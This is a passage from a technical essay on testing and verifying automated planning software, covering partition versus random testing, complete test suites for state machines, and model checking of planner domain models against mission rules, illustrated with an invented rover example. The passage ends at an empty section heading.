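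A faulty program can pass this one test and still violate the axiom. Suppose the program checks only the number added last. It returns false for both sides of this test, so it passes, and it also passes the tests for the other two isin axioms. But if c is 1::[] instead of 3::[], the program returns false for isin(1, 0::1::[]) and true for isin(1, 1::[]), which violates the axiom. The program passes at one point in the class and fails at another, so the uniformity hypothesis is false for this program.

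Unfolding divides the class into smaller ones. The right-hand side of the third axiom contains isin(x, c), which the three isin axioms themselves define. Applying each of them in turn gives three cases:

| Condition on c | Required value of isin(x, y::c) | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| c is empty | false | isin(1, 0::[]) = false |
| the last number added to c is x | true | isin(1, 0::1::[]) = true |
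| the last number added to c is not x | isin(x, c′), where c′ is the rest of c | isin(1, 0::2::3::[]) = isin(1, 3::[]) |

The middle test catches the faulty program. There are now eight tests instead of six, and each relies on a weaker assumption. A program that looked at the last two numbers would still pass all eight, so the tester might unfold the last case again, which makes ten. Unfolding without limit produces an infinite test set very close to the exhaustive one. Gaudel and Le Gall report that in practice one or two levels of unfolding give what test engineers consider good coverage.

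Marre wrote a program called LOFT that automates this process. It splits the classes and then solves the preconditions to find a value in each. Picking values without solving the preconditions would waste tests, because an instance whose precondition is false passes whatever the program does.

Gaudel's *Testing can be formal, too* describes a trial of LOFT on the driving system of an automatic subway. The door-control module had 25 axioms, which gave 254 tests. Of these, 230 concerned the emergency stop, and some combined conditions that the certification process had not yet considered.

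The same strategy worked badly for the module that prevented speeding. One axiom set the speed limit to the lowest of four speeds, and splitting it fully would have produced 25,920 tests. Most of the distinctions seemed pointless, since the order of the other three speeds doesn't affect the answer if the target speed is the lowest. The testers chose a coarser division based on how the target speed compared with each of the others. Whether this was safe depended on the code as well as the axiom, because a program that finds the minimum by comparing speeds in pairs may follow different paths for different orders.

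### A hypothesis about the program

A specification shows which inputs a program should treat alike, but the program may treat them differently. The container axioms don't mention 4,096, yet a programmer could write an isin that goes wrong only for that number. A specification can therefore suggest a uniformity hypothesis but can't prove it. Bernot and colleagues count it as an advantage that their tests don't depend on the code, because testers can reuse them when the program changes. But a hypothesis that holds for one version of the program may fail for the next.

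Bernot also points out that, by the definition of validity, if an incorrect program passes the tests, the hypotheses must be false. So after a pass, either the program is correct or the hypotheses are false, and the tests can't show which.

Gaudel reports an experiment that gives some idea of how often such hypotheses fail. Researchers at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse had made 1,345 altered versions, or mutants, of a small C procedure from a nuclear safety shutdown system. The experimenters used LOFT to select five sets of 282 tests, which relied on the same hypotheses and differed only in the arbitrary values chosen from each class. Each set rejected between 96.51% and 97.84% of the mutants, a better result than that of a strategy that covers every path through the code.

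These percentages mean that 47 mutants survived the weakest set and 29 survived the strongest. At least 18 mutants therefore passed one set and failed another. Those 18 were faulty, because they failed a set, and the hypotheses were false for them, since otherwise the choice of values would have made no difference. The method found most of the faults, but a pass did not prove correctness, as it would have if the hypotheses were true.

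Evidence for uniformity has to come from the program. For instance, a reader of the source code might confirm that isin treats every number the same way. Hierons, Bogdanov and colleagues suggest in *Using Formal Specifications to Support Testing* that if program analysis could prove such conditions, tests could establish correctness, despite Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence.

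Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, explain why this is difficult. They consider a program that classifies triangles, and group its inputs by the answer it gives and the answer it should give. Each group is uniform, because the program is either right on every input in it or wrong on every one. One group, for example, contains the triangles that are only isosceles but that the program calls equilateral. The program is correct if and only if every group where the two answers differ is empty. Trying many triangles without finding one in these groups doesn't show that they are empty. Showing that takes a proof, which would make the tests unnecessary.

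### Does dividing the inputs help?

If uniformity held in every class, one test per class would expose any fault the classes covered. In practice it holds only roughly, and researchers have disagreed about how much partition testing, which takes tests from each class, then improves on random testing, which ignores the classes.

Let θ be the fraction of all inputs on which the program fails and θᵢ the fraction in class i. The chance of finding at least one failure is

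- 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ with n random tests
- 1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ with nᵢ tests from each class i.

If there are K equally likely classes, and every input fails in one class while none fail in the others, one test per class is certain to find the fault. K random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as K grows. Even with this perfect division, random testing is therefore nearly two-thirds as effective as testing each class.

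Partition testing has less of an advantage over random testing when the classes are less uniform. Duran and Ntafos simulated such classes in 1984 and found little difference between the two methods. Hamlet and Taylor varied the parameters of this model and found that random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. In one of the original cases, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests, so random testing could well take less effort once the work of devising the classes is included.

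Hamlet and Taylor acknowledge that these results depend on the model. The model's programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than a released program should, and failures were no more common in classes that random tests rarely reached. Hamlet and Taylor therefore tried another model in which random tests rarely reached 24 of the 25 classes. When the overall failure rate was low, partition testing was clearly better if each of the 24 classes had at least a 1% chance of containing only failing inputs. If that chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better. Making the classes less uniform reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that dividing the inputs helps when it puts more tests where failures are likely, and that uniformity matters much less.

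Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied the question mathematically and found that partition testing can be better or worse than random testing. Suppose a program has 100 possible inputs and fails on nine of them, and a tester divides the inputs into a small class of 10 and a large class of 90. The chance of finding a failure depends on which class contains the nine:

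| Tests | All nine in the small class | All nine in the large class |
|---|---|---|
| one from each class | 90% | 10% |
| two at random | 17% | 17% |
| one from the small class, nine from the large | 90% | 61.3% |
| ten at random | 61.1% | 61.1% |

With one test from each class, partition testing does much better than random testing if the failures are in the small class and worse if they are in the large one. Weyuker and Jeng proved that it never does worse if the classes are equal in size and get equal numbers of tests. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended this to classes of any size, if each class gets tests in proportion to its size, as in the last two rows of partition and random tests above.

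Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, report that allocating tests in proportion to class size is the only allocation that is safe for every program. The gain is often small. In an experiment with errors planted in published programs, a version with equal classes and one test in each improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at best. They recommend proportional allocation for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, but don't claim it is always the best choice. Uniformity-based testing usually takes one value from each class regardless of size, so the safety guarantee doesn't apply to it.

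Other replies challenged the assumptions behind the comparison. Nair, James and colleagues argued in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) that some earlier negative conclusions about partition testing were incorrect. Gutjahr (1999) showed that treating the failure rates as known in advance systematically favours random testing.

To illustrate Gutjahr's point, suppose there are two equally likely classes and the program fails on exactly half the inputs in each. Two tests have a 75% chance of finding a failure, whether the tester takes one from each class or picks both at random. Now suppose each class independently has an even chance of failing on all its inputs or on none. The average failure rate is still one half, and one test from each class still has a 75% chance of finding a failure. Two random tests have only a 62.5% chance, because both may land in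 a class that never fails while the other class always does.

These replies mostly concern the chance of finding a fault. Hamlet and Taylor's title refers instead to how much confidence to have in a program after it passes. They calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million passes on inputs drawn from real use. With one pass in each of 100 classes, a tester can be highly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. If uniformity held in all 100 classes, and they covered every input, the same 100 passes would prove the program correct. Almost all the support for that conclusion would have to come from the tester's reasons for believing the hypothesis.

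## When a formal model justifies letting one test stand for many

For a planner, such reasons could come from the domain model, which states exactly when each action is allowed and what it changes. The argument for relying on the model has three premises:

1. The domain model divides the possible inputs into classes. Within each class the same constraints bind, meaning that they rule out the same options.
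2. The engine's response to an input depends only on which constraints bind.
3. When the rover, or whatever else the planner controls, carries out the plans for a class, either all of them succeed or all of them fail.

If all three premises are true, one test per class is enough. Without the premise about the world, we can conclude only that an engine that returns a plan correct under the model for one input will do so for every input in the class.

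The invented rover is a simple example if its starting charge is treated as the only input. Under the model, the rover can't go straight to B with 0 to 54 units, so the engine has to include a recharge. With 55 to 100 units, it can go directly. By this argument, the two classes would need one test each, say at 30 and at 90.

### Finding the classes

The premise about classes is true almost by definition, since a tester can always group inputs by which constraints bind, but finding the boundaries between groups is difficult. Smith and colleagues define a coverage criterion as a way of grouping inputs that lead to "qualitatively similar behavior" and taking one test from each group. For expert systems, which apply if-then rules, testers can work backwards from each possible diagnosis to the inputs that would produce it. Working backwards from a plan is much harder because the planner finds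 it by search.

Smith and colleagues suggest two criteria that might suit planners. One is constraint coverage, which requires the tests to use each constraint in the domain model at least once, in each of the forms it can take. The criterion is easy to measure but weak. One test of the rover at 50 units produces a plan that recharges, drives over sand, takes the image and transmits it. That plan uses every constraint that any optimal plan can use, but the test doesn't check whether the engine handles direct trips correctly.

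Goal-interaction coverage concentrates on goals that compete. If two kinds of goal both use power, the tests should include one case where several goals of the first kind need too much power, one where several of the second kind do, and one where a mixture does. To limit the number of cases, testers could ignore weak interactions. They could not cover every combination of constraints for the Remote Agent. Its planner had about 200 timing constraints, and if each could either bind or not, there would be up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations. Most would be impossible, but deciding whether an arbitrary set of goals is achievable is at least as hard as planning.

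The Remote Agent team did find the boundaries for one input, the plan's start time. Shortly before the May 1999 experiment, when the goals were final, the team used its knowledge of the model to identify 25 start times at which the plan's structure would change. It then ran 88 cases at, near and between these times. The cases exposed two new bugs, and the team estimated from the results that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of possible start times.

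The 0.5% can't be the share of the 88 cases that failed, since even one failure would be 1.1%. The team presumably weighted each result by the length of the range of start times it represented. If so, the estimate depends on the planner behaving the same way throughout each range. The analysis was worth doing because it found bugs that hundreds of earlier cases had missed, but it covered only one of the planner's 20 parameters.

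Boundaries are harder to find when they depend on several inputs at once. The ion-drive bug that the team found by luck depended on three continuous quantities: a start-up time, a turn time and the time left before the next session of navigation images. Smith and colleagues say that an equation relating the three would have identified the values to test. They don't give the equation, but if the drive had to start and the spacecraft had to turn before the session began, the boundary would lie where the start-up time plus the turn time equals the time available. A tester who picks a high, a middle and a low value for each quantity separately may never test values near it.

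The rover's boundary at 55 is also a sum. No action in the model mentions 55, which is the total for the drive, the image and the transmission. Software can do this kind of calculation for a given plan. *Towards Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes* (2019) treats chosen quantities as unknowns and defines a plan's robustness envelope as the set of values for which the plan remains valid. If the rover starts with b units and the sand route costs c, the envelope of the sand plan is

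b ≥ c + 25

With c = 30, this gives the boundary at 55.

### Deriving tests from flight rules

A tester can also derive classes from the requirements. NASA's flight rules are requirements that every plan must satisfy, such as "all instruments must be stowed when the rover is moving". *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, 2009) reports that engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center checked domain models against such rules by hand, relying on their own expertise, with no guarantee of coverage. PDVer generates the tests automatically.

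Its coverage criterion extends one from aviation software, called modified condition/decision coverage. That criterion requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "a or b", three tests are enough: one where only a is true, one where only b is true and one where neither is. A flight rule applies to a whole plan, so the extended criterion applies to sequences of states. Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, in *Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)*, derive three tests for the rule about instruments:

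| Situation the plan has to reach | Expected result |
|---|---|
| rover still, instruments out | a plan exists |
| rover moving, instruments stowed | a plan exists |
| rover moving, instruments out | no plan exists |

The tests that should produce a plan are included because a rule can hold trivially. For example, a model in which the rover could never move would satisfy this rule.

PDVer turns each situation into an extra planning goal and runs the engine on it. If the engine finds a plan in which the rover moves with its instruments out, the model permits a violation. If it finds no such plan, the model may be sound, or the engine may have missed a plan. Raimondi and colleagues call a missed plan potentially the most critical case, because a tester could mistake it for confirmation that the model is sound.

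An expected plan can also fail to appear even when the model contains no error. Raimondi and colleagues tried PDVer on a competition model of planetary rovers, with a rule that a rover at any waypoint must eventually have an analysis of the rock there. The engine found no plan for a test that covered all waypoints together, because the rover in that problem could not reach all of them. When the test named one waypoint that the rover did visit, the engine found a plan.

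Classes based on requirements can differ from those based on the model's constraints. For example, one mission rule is that the rover's battery must never fall below 10 units. According to the model, direct trips that start with 55 to 64 units break this rule, and those that start with 65 or more keep it. The rule therefore adds a boundary at 65, although the engine returns the same plan on both sides of it.

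### Proving that one test per class is enough

Even with the right classes, a program may treat members of the same class differently. For some programs, testers can rule this out. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) explains how, using the controller of an autonomous freight train as its example. The controller receives measurements such as position and speed, and outputs a command for the engine to accelerate, coast or brake. Since the measurements are real numbers, there are infinitely many possible inputs.

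The controller's model is a state machine, a set of states with transitions between them. Each transition has a guard, a condition that must be true for the controller to take it. Guards concern, for example, whether the power is on, whether there is an obstacle and whether the train is exceeding its maximum speed of 22 metres per second. Listing every possible combination of true and false guards gives 28 classes of input. One class contains every input with the power off, because nothing else matters then. Another contains inputs where the train has power, a clear track, a reliable position and a long way to go, but is moving too fast.

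Replacing each input with its class produces a finite machine with 28 inputs, three outputs and six states. A standard algorithm then generates about 600 test sequences, none longer than four steps. Reaching any state takes at most two steps, trying an input takes a third, and the last step checks which state the controller is now in. Finally, the tester picks one concrete input for each class.

This test suite is complete under certain conditions, meaning that every correct controller passes it and every faulty one fails at least one test. In the simplest version, the code must have no more states than the model and must use the same guards. The guarantee needs both conditions. If the code compared the speed with 25 instead of 22, a test at 30 would pass and miss the fault at 23. If the code entered an extra state after 100 commands, four-step tests would never reach it.

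Testers can check both conditions by static analysis, which examines code without running it. If both hold, the uniformity hypothesis follows from facts about the code rather than from the tester's judgement, and 600 passed tests amount to a proof that the controller agrees with its model.

A fault domain is the set of programs for which such a guarantee holds. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) describes the fault domain as reflecting the tester's assumptions about possible faults. These assumptions need to be realistic but still allow a test suite of manageable size. One widely studied fault domain contains all machines with at most m states. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of states the code might have beyond those in the model.

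Whether a test suite is complete also depends on what it is meant to check. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives an example with three states, where four tests are enough to check one requirement and five are enough to check full agreement with the model. An implementation that meets the requirement but differs from the model passes the four tests. It fails the fifth, which supplies the same input three times, because it gives the wrong output the third time.

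Complete strategies have some value even when nobody can run the whole suite. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) points out that if a strategy converges to an exhaustive suite, each new test adds some assurance. Tests chosen by intuition may just repeat what earlier ones covered.

### Why planning engines are harder

A general planning engine does not meet the conditions that make the train controller's tests complete. Its code contains general search routines instead of a copy of the rover's guards. Its behaviour also depends on all the partial plans in its memory, so it has far more possible states than the controller's six. Eder and colleagues recommend complete test suites only for individual software modules.

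The engine's behaviour also depends on details that have nothing to do with the constraints, such as the order in which the model lists its actions. A domain model is a set of actions, so the order makes no difference to its meaning. Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*, measured how much difference it makes to engines. They took 13 domain models from the 2014 planning competition and produced 50 versions of each by randomly reordering the actions, the conditions and effects within them, and the declarations. Then they ran 12 planners on every version, with 20 problems per domain and a limit of 300 seconds per problem. These are the results for five of the planners:

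| Planner | Problems solved with the best orders | Problems solved with the worst orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cedalion | 145 | 144 |
| Arvandherd | 151 | 121 |
| Jasper | 133 | 96 |
| Mercury | 107 | 103 |
| Probe | 104 | 67 |

These are extremes, because Vallati and colleagues picked the best and worst order separately for each domain. Probe typically solved about 83 problems. Still, in the CityCar domain, Probe solved 15 of the 20 problems with one order and four with another.

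Vallati and colleagues think the main cause is how engines break ties. A search often has several partial plans that look equally good, and many engines take whichever comes first or last. Reordering the actions changes that choice and can send the search in a completely different direction. Cedalion and Mercury may be more stable because they use software that sorts the actions alphabetically before the search. Their tie-breaking then depends on the names the modeller chose for the actions, which is just as arbitrary.

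The order in which a model lists routes can also hide a bug. One example is the faulty rover engine that stops at the first plan it finds and considers recharging last. It returns a suboptimal plan for 96 of the 101 possible starting charges if the model lists the rock route first, but an optimal plan for all 101 if the sand route comes first. With the sand route first, a tester could try every possible input and see no failures, yet the fault would appear if someone reordered the routes.

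Howe and Dahlman (2002), in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*, examined eight assumptions that researchers commonly made when comparing planners. They found that most lacked empirical support and that planners varied in how they reacted. According to Vallati and colleagues, the study had already shown that reordering actions and preconditions could affect performance.

Names matter even more when a language model does the planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 planning problems, first with the original names and then with every name replaced by a random string. The constraints stayed the same, but the number of problems solved fell from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 and from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Corrêa and colleagues treat conventional planners as unaffected by renaming.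 That may not quite hold for planners that sort actions alphabetically, since new names could change how they break ties.

Many engines also make random choices during the search. The Remote Agent's planner did, so Smith and colleagues included its random seed among the test parameters and tried three values. Three may be far too few. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) describes repeated randomised searches on the same Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes to target positions. For some puzzles, running times varied so much that restarting the search at random could reduce the average by orders of magnitude.

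Planning the movement of a solid object can be just as unpredictable. In *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), a planner tried random positions and orientations to move an object through a narrow passage. A lucky one could lead to a solution almost immediately, but a third of the single-threaded runs were still unfinished after 3,000 seconds. The planner was given the same problem in every run, so dividing the inputs into classes could not have predicted which runs would fail.

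Nearly all this evidence concerns convergence, meaning whether a planner finds a plan in time. It doesn't suggest that reordering a model often makes a sound engine return an invalid plan, and a separate checker would catch any invalid plan. But a passed convergence test applies at most to the exact model file, seed, time limit and computer used in the test, so reordering the file should count as a change that requires new tests.

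Testers can also reorder the file deliberately, as a form of metamorphic testing. If reordering alone changes the cost of the best plan, the engine is faulty. *Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi Agent Path Finding Algorithms* uses the same kind of comparison on programs that plan routes for several agents at once, systematically changing the maps and the agents to find cases where a program misses a solution or returns a poor one.

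### The same class in the world

Suppose that the rover's engine is flawless and two tests are enough to establish what plans it will return. Field tests at 30 and at 90 units then check whether those plans work. From 30, the rover recharges to 100, completes the job and has 30 units left. Every other start in its class ends the same way, because recharging removes the differences between them. From 90, the rover goes directly and finishes with 20 units. Both tests pass, but the full range looks like this:

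| Starting charge | Number of values | Plan | Result under the model | Result in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–54 | 55 | recharge, then sand | success | success |
| 55–69 | 15 | sand | success | failure |
| 70–100 | 31 | sand | success | success |

The rover fails from 15 of the 46 starting charges in the direct class, and the test at 90 misses all of them. A tester who picked one value from the class at random would miss the problem about two times in three. The tester would have to try seven different values, chosen at random, to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

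Dividing the class more finely doesn't put a boundary in the right place. The rover needs 30 units to drive over sand, 40 to take an image as well and 55 to finish the job. For the rock route, the figures are 35, 45 and 60. Using all six figures as boundaries gives seven classes, and the reserve rule adds an eighth by splitting at 65. None of the boundaries is at 70, because that figure depends on how many units the sand route really takes, and the model's figure for that is wrong.

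Finer classes could still expose the error by luck. The rover fails throughout the class from 55 to 59, so any field test in that class would fail. A tester who prefers boundary values would also find the error by starting at exactly 55, where the plan has no margin under the model. But if the sand route used 30 units on warm days and 45 on cold ones, even the test at 55 would pass on a warm day. The model doesn't include temperature, so no class derived from it can separate warm days from cold ones.

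A better oracle would help more than extra classes. The model predicts that a rover starting with 90 units of energy will finish with 35, but it finishes with 20. A tester who checks only whether the image arrived will record a pass. A tester who also reads the battery meter will notice that 15 units are missing and, after tracing the loss to the drive, can work out that direct trips starting with fewer than 70 units will fail. This assumes that the next drive will use as much energy as the last, which is a uniformity hypothesis about sand. Only further drives or the physics of wheels and soil can provide evidence for it.

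*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that every real Mars rover mission so far has had trouble predicting how much of its resources its activities will use. Operators traditionally coped by using conservative models. The Perseverance rover has regularly used an on-board planner since October 2023. JPL (2025), the laboratory that runs the mission, says the planner adjusts to unexpected temperatures, battery performance and activity durations. It revises the schedule 16 times a day on average, according to *Trusted AI on Mars*. Revising the plan wouldn't save the invented rover, though, because it can recharge only at A and doesn't detect the missing charge until it is at B.

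The train controller has the same limitation, even though its tests amount to a proof. Its calculations assume that the brakes slow the train by 1 metre per second every second, so a train travelling at 22 metres per second needs 22²/2 = 242 metres to stop. If a slippery track halved the braking, the train would need 484 metres, and a controller that had passed all 600 tests would stop the train 242 metres past the intended point.

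Eder and colleagues don't expect the module's tests to cover such things. Some of the test sequences are physically implausible, such as one in which the train is suddenly close to its destination. These are useful for checking the code but would make poor tests of a whole train. Eder and colleagues conclude that the formulas defining the classes don't contain enough information to choose realistic values, so testers need the laws of motion and advice from experts on the system.

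Gu and Enoiu, in *Model-Based Policy Synthesis and Test-Case Generation for Autonomous Systems*, similarly separate the two kinds of evidence. They use model checking to guarantee that a vehicle's policy will accomplish its mission no matter how the modelled environment behaves. The guarantee depends on what they call the policy's premises, such as how long each action may take. Because a real vehicle never follows its planned path exactly, they generate separate tests for the controller that steers it.

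A formal model can justify running one test per class of inputs on an engine if analysis of the code shows that the engine distinguishes between inputs only as the model does. Such analysis is realistic for a small controller but not yet for a general planner's search. A model can't justify one field test per class in the same way. A proof can connect the code to the model because both are formal texts, but Gaudel (2017) points out in *Testing from Formal Specifications, a unifying framework* that a model "is not the system", which is embedded in the physical world. Gaudel lists knowledge of the operational environment as a separate source of hypotheses for selecting tests, alongside the conditions in the specification.

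A modeller can put some of that knowledge into the model. If the sand route may use from 30 to 45 units, the condition b ≥ c + 25 guarantees success only for starts with at least 70 units, so a tester would know to treat starts with 55 to 69 units separately. But someone has to measure the sand to get the upper figure of 45.

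## Checking a domain model against written requirements

Besides running field tests, an analyst can look for faults in a domain model by using a model checker to search for a plan that breaks one of the mission's rules. A model checker examines every state that a formal model can reach and looks for one that violates a stated property, so if it finishes its search, it hasn't missed any violation in the model. PDVer uses a planning engine for a similar search, but a planning engine may miss a plan that exists.

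### Searching the rover's model

Suppose the rover's mission team learns that the heaters need 20 units overnight and raises the required reserve from 10 units to 20, but the domain model still contains no reserve.

To check it, the analyst first lists the variables that make up a state. The rover needs four: its place (A or B), its charge (0 to 100), whether it has taken the image, and whether it has transmitted the image. That makes 2 × 101 × 2 × 2 = 808 possible states. The analyst can leave out the total energy used, because no precondition depends on it.

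Each action then becomes a rule for moving between states. With a prime marking a variable's next value, the drive over sand is:

place = A and charge ≥ 30 → place′ = B and charge′ = charge − 30

The requirement becomes a formula in temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of states. G means "in every state", so the reserve rule is G(charge ≥ 20).

The model checker begins at the starting state, applies every action the model allows, stores the new states and repeats. If the rover starts with 60 units, and the model allows only one image and one transmission, the search goes like this:

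| Actions so far | New states | Rule broken? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at A with 60 | no |
| 1 | at A with 100; at B with 30 or 25 | no |
| 2 | at B with 70 or 65; at B with the image and 20 | no |
| 2 | at B with the image and 15 | yes |

The checker stops and reports the path to the last state, called a counterexample. In this path, the rover drives over rock and takes the image. A complete search would visit 14 states, including the end of the sand plan, where the rover has 5 units left in the model.

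The modeller can fix this by making every action leave at least 20 units. Driving over sand then requires 50 units instead of 30, and transmitting requires 35 instead of 15. When the analyst runs the checker again, it finds no violation, and when starting with 60 units, the engine now recharges before setting out.

### The first NASA studies

Real planners use richer modelling languages than model checkers do, so much of the early work went into translation. In 1998, John Penix, Charles Pecheur and Klaus Havelund took a small model of an autonomous robot, written for the Remote Agent's planner, and translated it by hand for three model checkers, SMV, Spin and Murphi. Pecheur reports that the analysis found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds, while Spin and Murphi took about 30 seconds.

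Spin and Murphi visit states one at a time, while SMV represents sets of states as logical formulas. A single formula such as charge ≥ 20 covers 81 different charge levels. SMV's approach suits planner models, which allow many actions at each point and therefore have many states, most only a few steps from the start.

The 1998 translation ignored time. Pecheur's slides, *Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems*, include a constraint that requires the robot to start a repair between 10 and 20 time units before the hole counts as fixed. An untimed model can keep the order of these two events but not the limits on the time between them.

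Two years later, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund described a translation that kept the times in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*. UPPAAL is a model checker for systems with clocks. In their example, a rover takes between 3 and 9 time units to pick up a rock. The translation starts a clock when the pick-up begins, allows the rover to finish only once the clock has reached 3, and forces it to finish by 9. UPPAAL can then check whether the rover can ever get the rock, or whether two activities that should exclude each other can overlap. Khatib and colleagues give no running times. They report that the translation works well for models of limited size, but that complete planning models are much too complex for it.

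Later work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) returned to untimed models and handled ones of realistic size. *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005) used Spin to search for undesirable plans. *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (Havelund, Groce and colleagues) then automated the translation of models for Aspen, a JPL planner that was commanding the Earth Observing-1 satellite. The usual way to test an Aspen model was to run the planner with various goals and have people read about 100 of its plans.

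The satellite's model had about 7,300 lines and well over 100 activities, and the tool turned it into about 4,000 lines of Spin's language. The model's designers worried that the satellite's two cameras might use the data recorder at the same time. Spin found no plan in which they did:

| States explored | Time on one processor | Time on eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11.6 minutes | 89 seconds |
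| 2.5 billion | 2.6 days | 8 hours |

Neither search was complete. To save memory, Spin recorded visited states in a compressed form, so a new state could match one already recorded and be skipped. Havelund and colleagues conclude that unsafe plans are absent "with high probability", but they don't quantify that probability because they don't estimate how many states the searches missed. Still, 2.5 billion states are far more than anyone could cover by reading 100 plans.

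### Violations that no planner would produce

Shrinah and Eder object that a model checker may report a sequence of actions that no sound planner would return. In their example, taken from the 2005 study, a spacecraft had a buffer for four blocks of data, two activities that emptied it and a goal of scheduling five activities that filled it. Spin reported a sequence that used both emptying activities at the start, when the buffer was already empty, and then got stuck after four blocks. They point out that a planner would discard this sequence because it doesn't achieve the goal. A modeller who tries to eliminate such sequences may restrict the model needlessly and block useful plans. The objection assumes that the planner must meet the whole goal. If it may drop an activity it can't fit in, as some schedulers do, the sequence could be a real plan.

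The same thing happens with the rover's original model if it starts with 45 units. Driving over sand leaves 15, which breaks the reserve rule, so the checker reports it. But taking the image would then leave only 5 units, too few to transmit it. Every plan that sends the image from 45 units recharges first and finishes with at least 40.

Shrinah and Eder's remedy is to include the goal in the search. If p is the safety rule, g is the goal and F means "in some state", the checker looks for a sequence that satisfies

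F(not p) and F(g)

They also block every action once the goal is true, because a planner stops there. They tried this on a competition model of cave diving, in which a diver uses one oxygen tank for each swim or photograph and must never be stranded without oxygen. They gave Spin more of the problem at each stage:

| What the search included | What Spin reported |
|---|---|
| the safety rule only | the diver swims in with one tank and is stranded |
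| the goal of taking a photograph | the diver takes it but can't return |
| the goal of taking it and surfacing | the diver does both, then dives again and is stranded |
| the same goal, with no actions after it | no violation |

If the search finds nothing, it proves that every plan that begins at this start and stops when it first reaches this goal obeys the rule. The proof applies to the translated model, and Shrinah and Eder leave checking their translation to future work. Each goal needs its own search. For example, if the rover only has to reach B, driving over sand from 45 units is a complete plan that breaks the reserve rule. Shrinah and Eder expect repeated searches to be practical when there are few possible goals.

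The search may find a violation that the engine in use would never produce. For example, if the rover starts with 77 units, the checker would report the rock plan, which finishes with 17 units under the original model. The rover's engine always chooses the sand plan over it, because the sand plan finishes with 22.

Blocking actions after the goal doesn't remove unnecessary actions before it, although Shrinah and Eder's definition of a valid counterexample excludes redundant plans, which would still reach the goal with some actions left out. Suppose a rule forbids charging the battery above 90 units. From 80, the rover can send its image without recharging, yet the search would report a plan that recharges first. An analyst would have to recognise the recharge as unnecessary and decide whether the engine might include it anyway.

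### Rules that hold because nothing happens

A model can also satisfy a rule for the wrong reason, as when the rover that could never move satisfied the rule about stowing instruments. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and Raimondi and colleagues note that a model checker simply reports such a rule as true.

Havelund and colleagues found a similar problem in their own small example, a rover that drills and then transmits its results. The rover starts with 75 units of power, can gain 25 by charging and must always keep at least 10. Drilling uses 70 and transmitting uses 30. The researchers asked Spin to prove that the rover never transmits, expecting a counterexample that would serve as a plan. Spin returned one in which the rover transmitted before drilling, because the model didn't check that there was any data to send.

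They corrected this and ran Spin again, and it found no counterexample. The rover could no longer transmit at all, because drilling and transmitting would use all 100 available units and leave nothing for the reserve, so the model would have passed any rule about what must happen before a transmission. Havelund and colleagues raised the starting power to 85 and the battery's capacity from 100 to 110, which made a plan possible, and only then checked that drilling always came first. For a real rover, someone would also have to check whether the battery could hold 110 units.

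Shrinah and Eder guard against the problem by first checking that the goal is achievable. Otherwise, a goal-constrained search would find no rule violations in a model that allows no plan, such as the invented rover model with 80 units for each route.

In *Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning*, Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri check each action separately. They translate a timed planning problem into temporal logic with rational numbers and check whether the model allows any sequence of states that includes a given action. If it doesn't, the action's conditions contradict each other or the rest of the model. Their tool proved that every action could happen in all the domains of the 2014 planning competition, though it couldn't handle planning problems of realistic size.

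This query allows any starting state, so it can miss actions that are impossible in practice. If the modeller had entered 130 units for the sand route, the checker could start the rover with 130, unless the model also limited the battery to 100. An action that is possible from some state may also never occur on the way to a particular goal. To be sure a rule has been tested, the analyst needs a plan that includes the relevant action.

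### Comparing two models

Sometimes the best available reference is another model. A modeller may have tidied up an old model, or a program may have learned a new one from examples, and someone needs to check whether the new model can replace the old. *D-VAL* presents a tool for this check, which treats two domain models as functionally equivalent if they can solve the same set of problems, whatever objects those problems contain. The paper proves that the method is sound and complete, meaning that its verdicts are correct and that it can recognise every equivalent pair.

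Whether two models count as equivalent depends on which problems they are used for. For example, if the only goal is to send the image, the rover can achieve it from every starting charge in both the original model and a corrected one in which the sand route uses 45 units, because it can always recharge first. But if the goal is to reach B with at least 66 units left, the rover can achieve it only in the original model, where it can arrive with 100 − 30 = 70 units. In the corrected model it can arrive with at most 65, by taking the rock route.

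Equivalent models can also reach the same goal through different states. For example, one model might have separate actions for stowing the instruments and driving, while another combines them. An analyst who has checked the first model against a rule about intermediate states would therefore have to check the second one too.

### Model checking a driving planner

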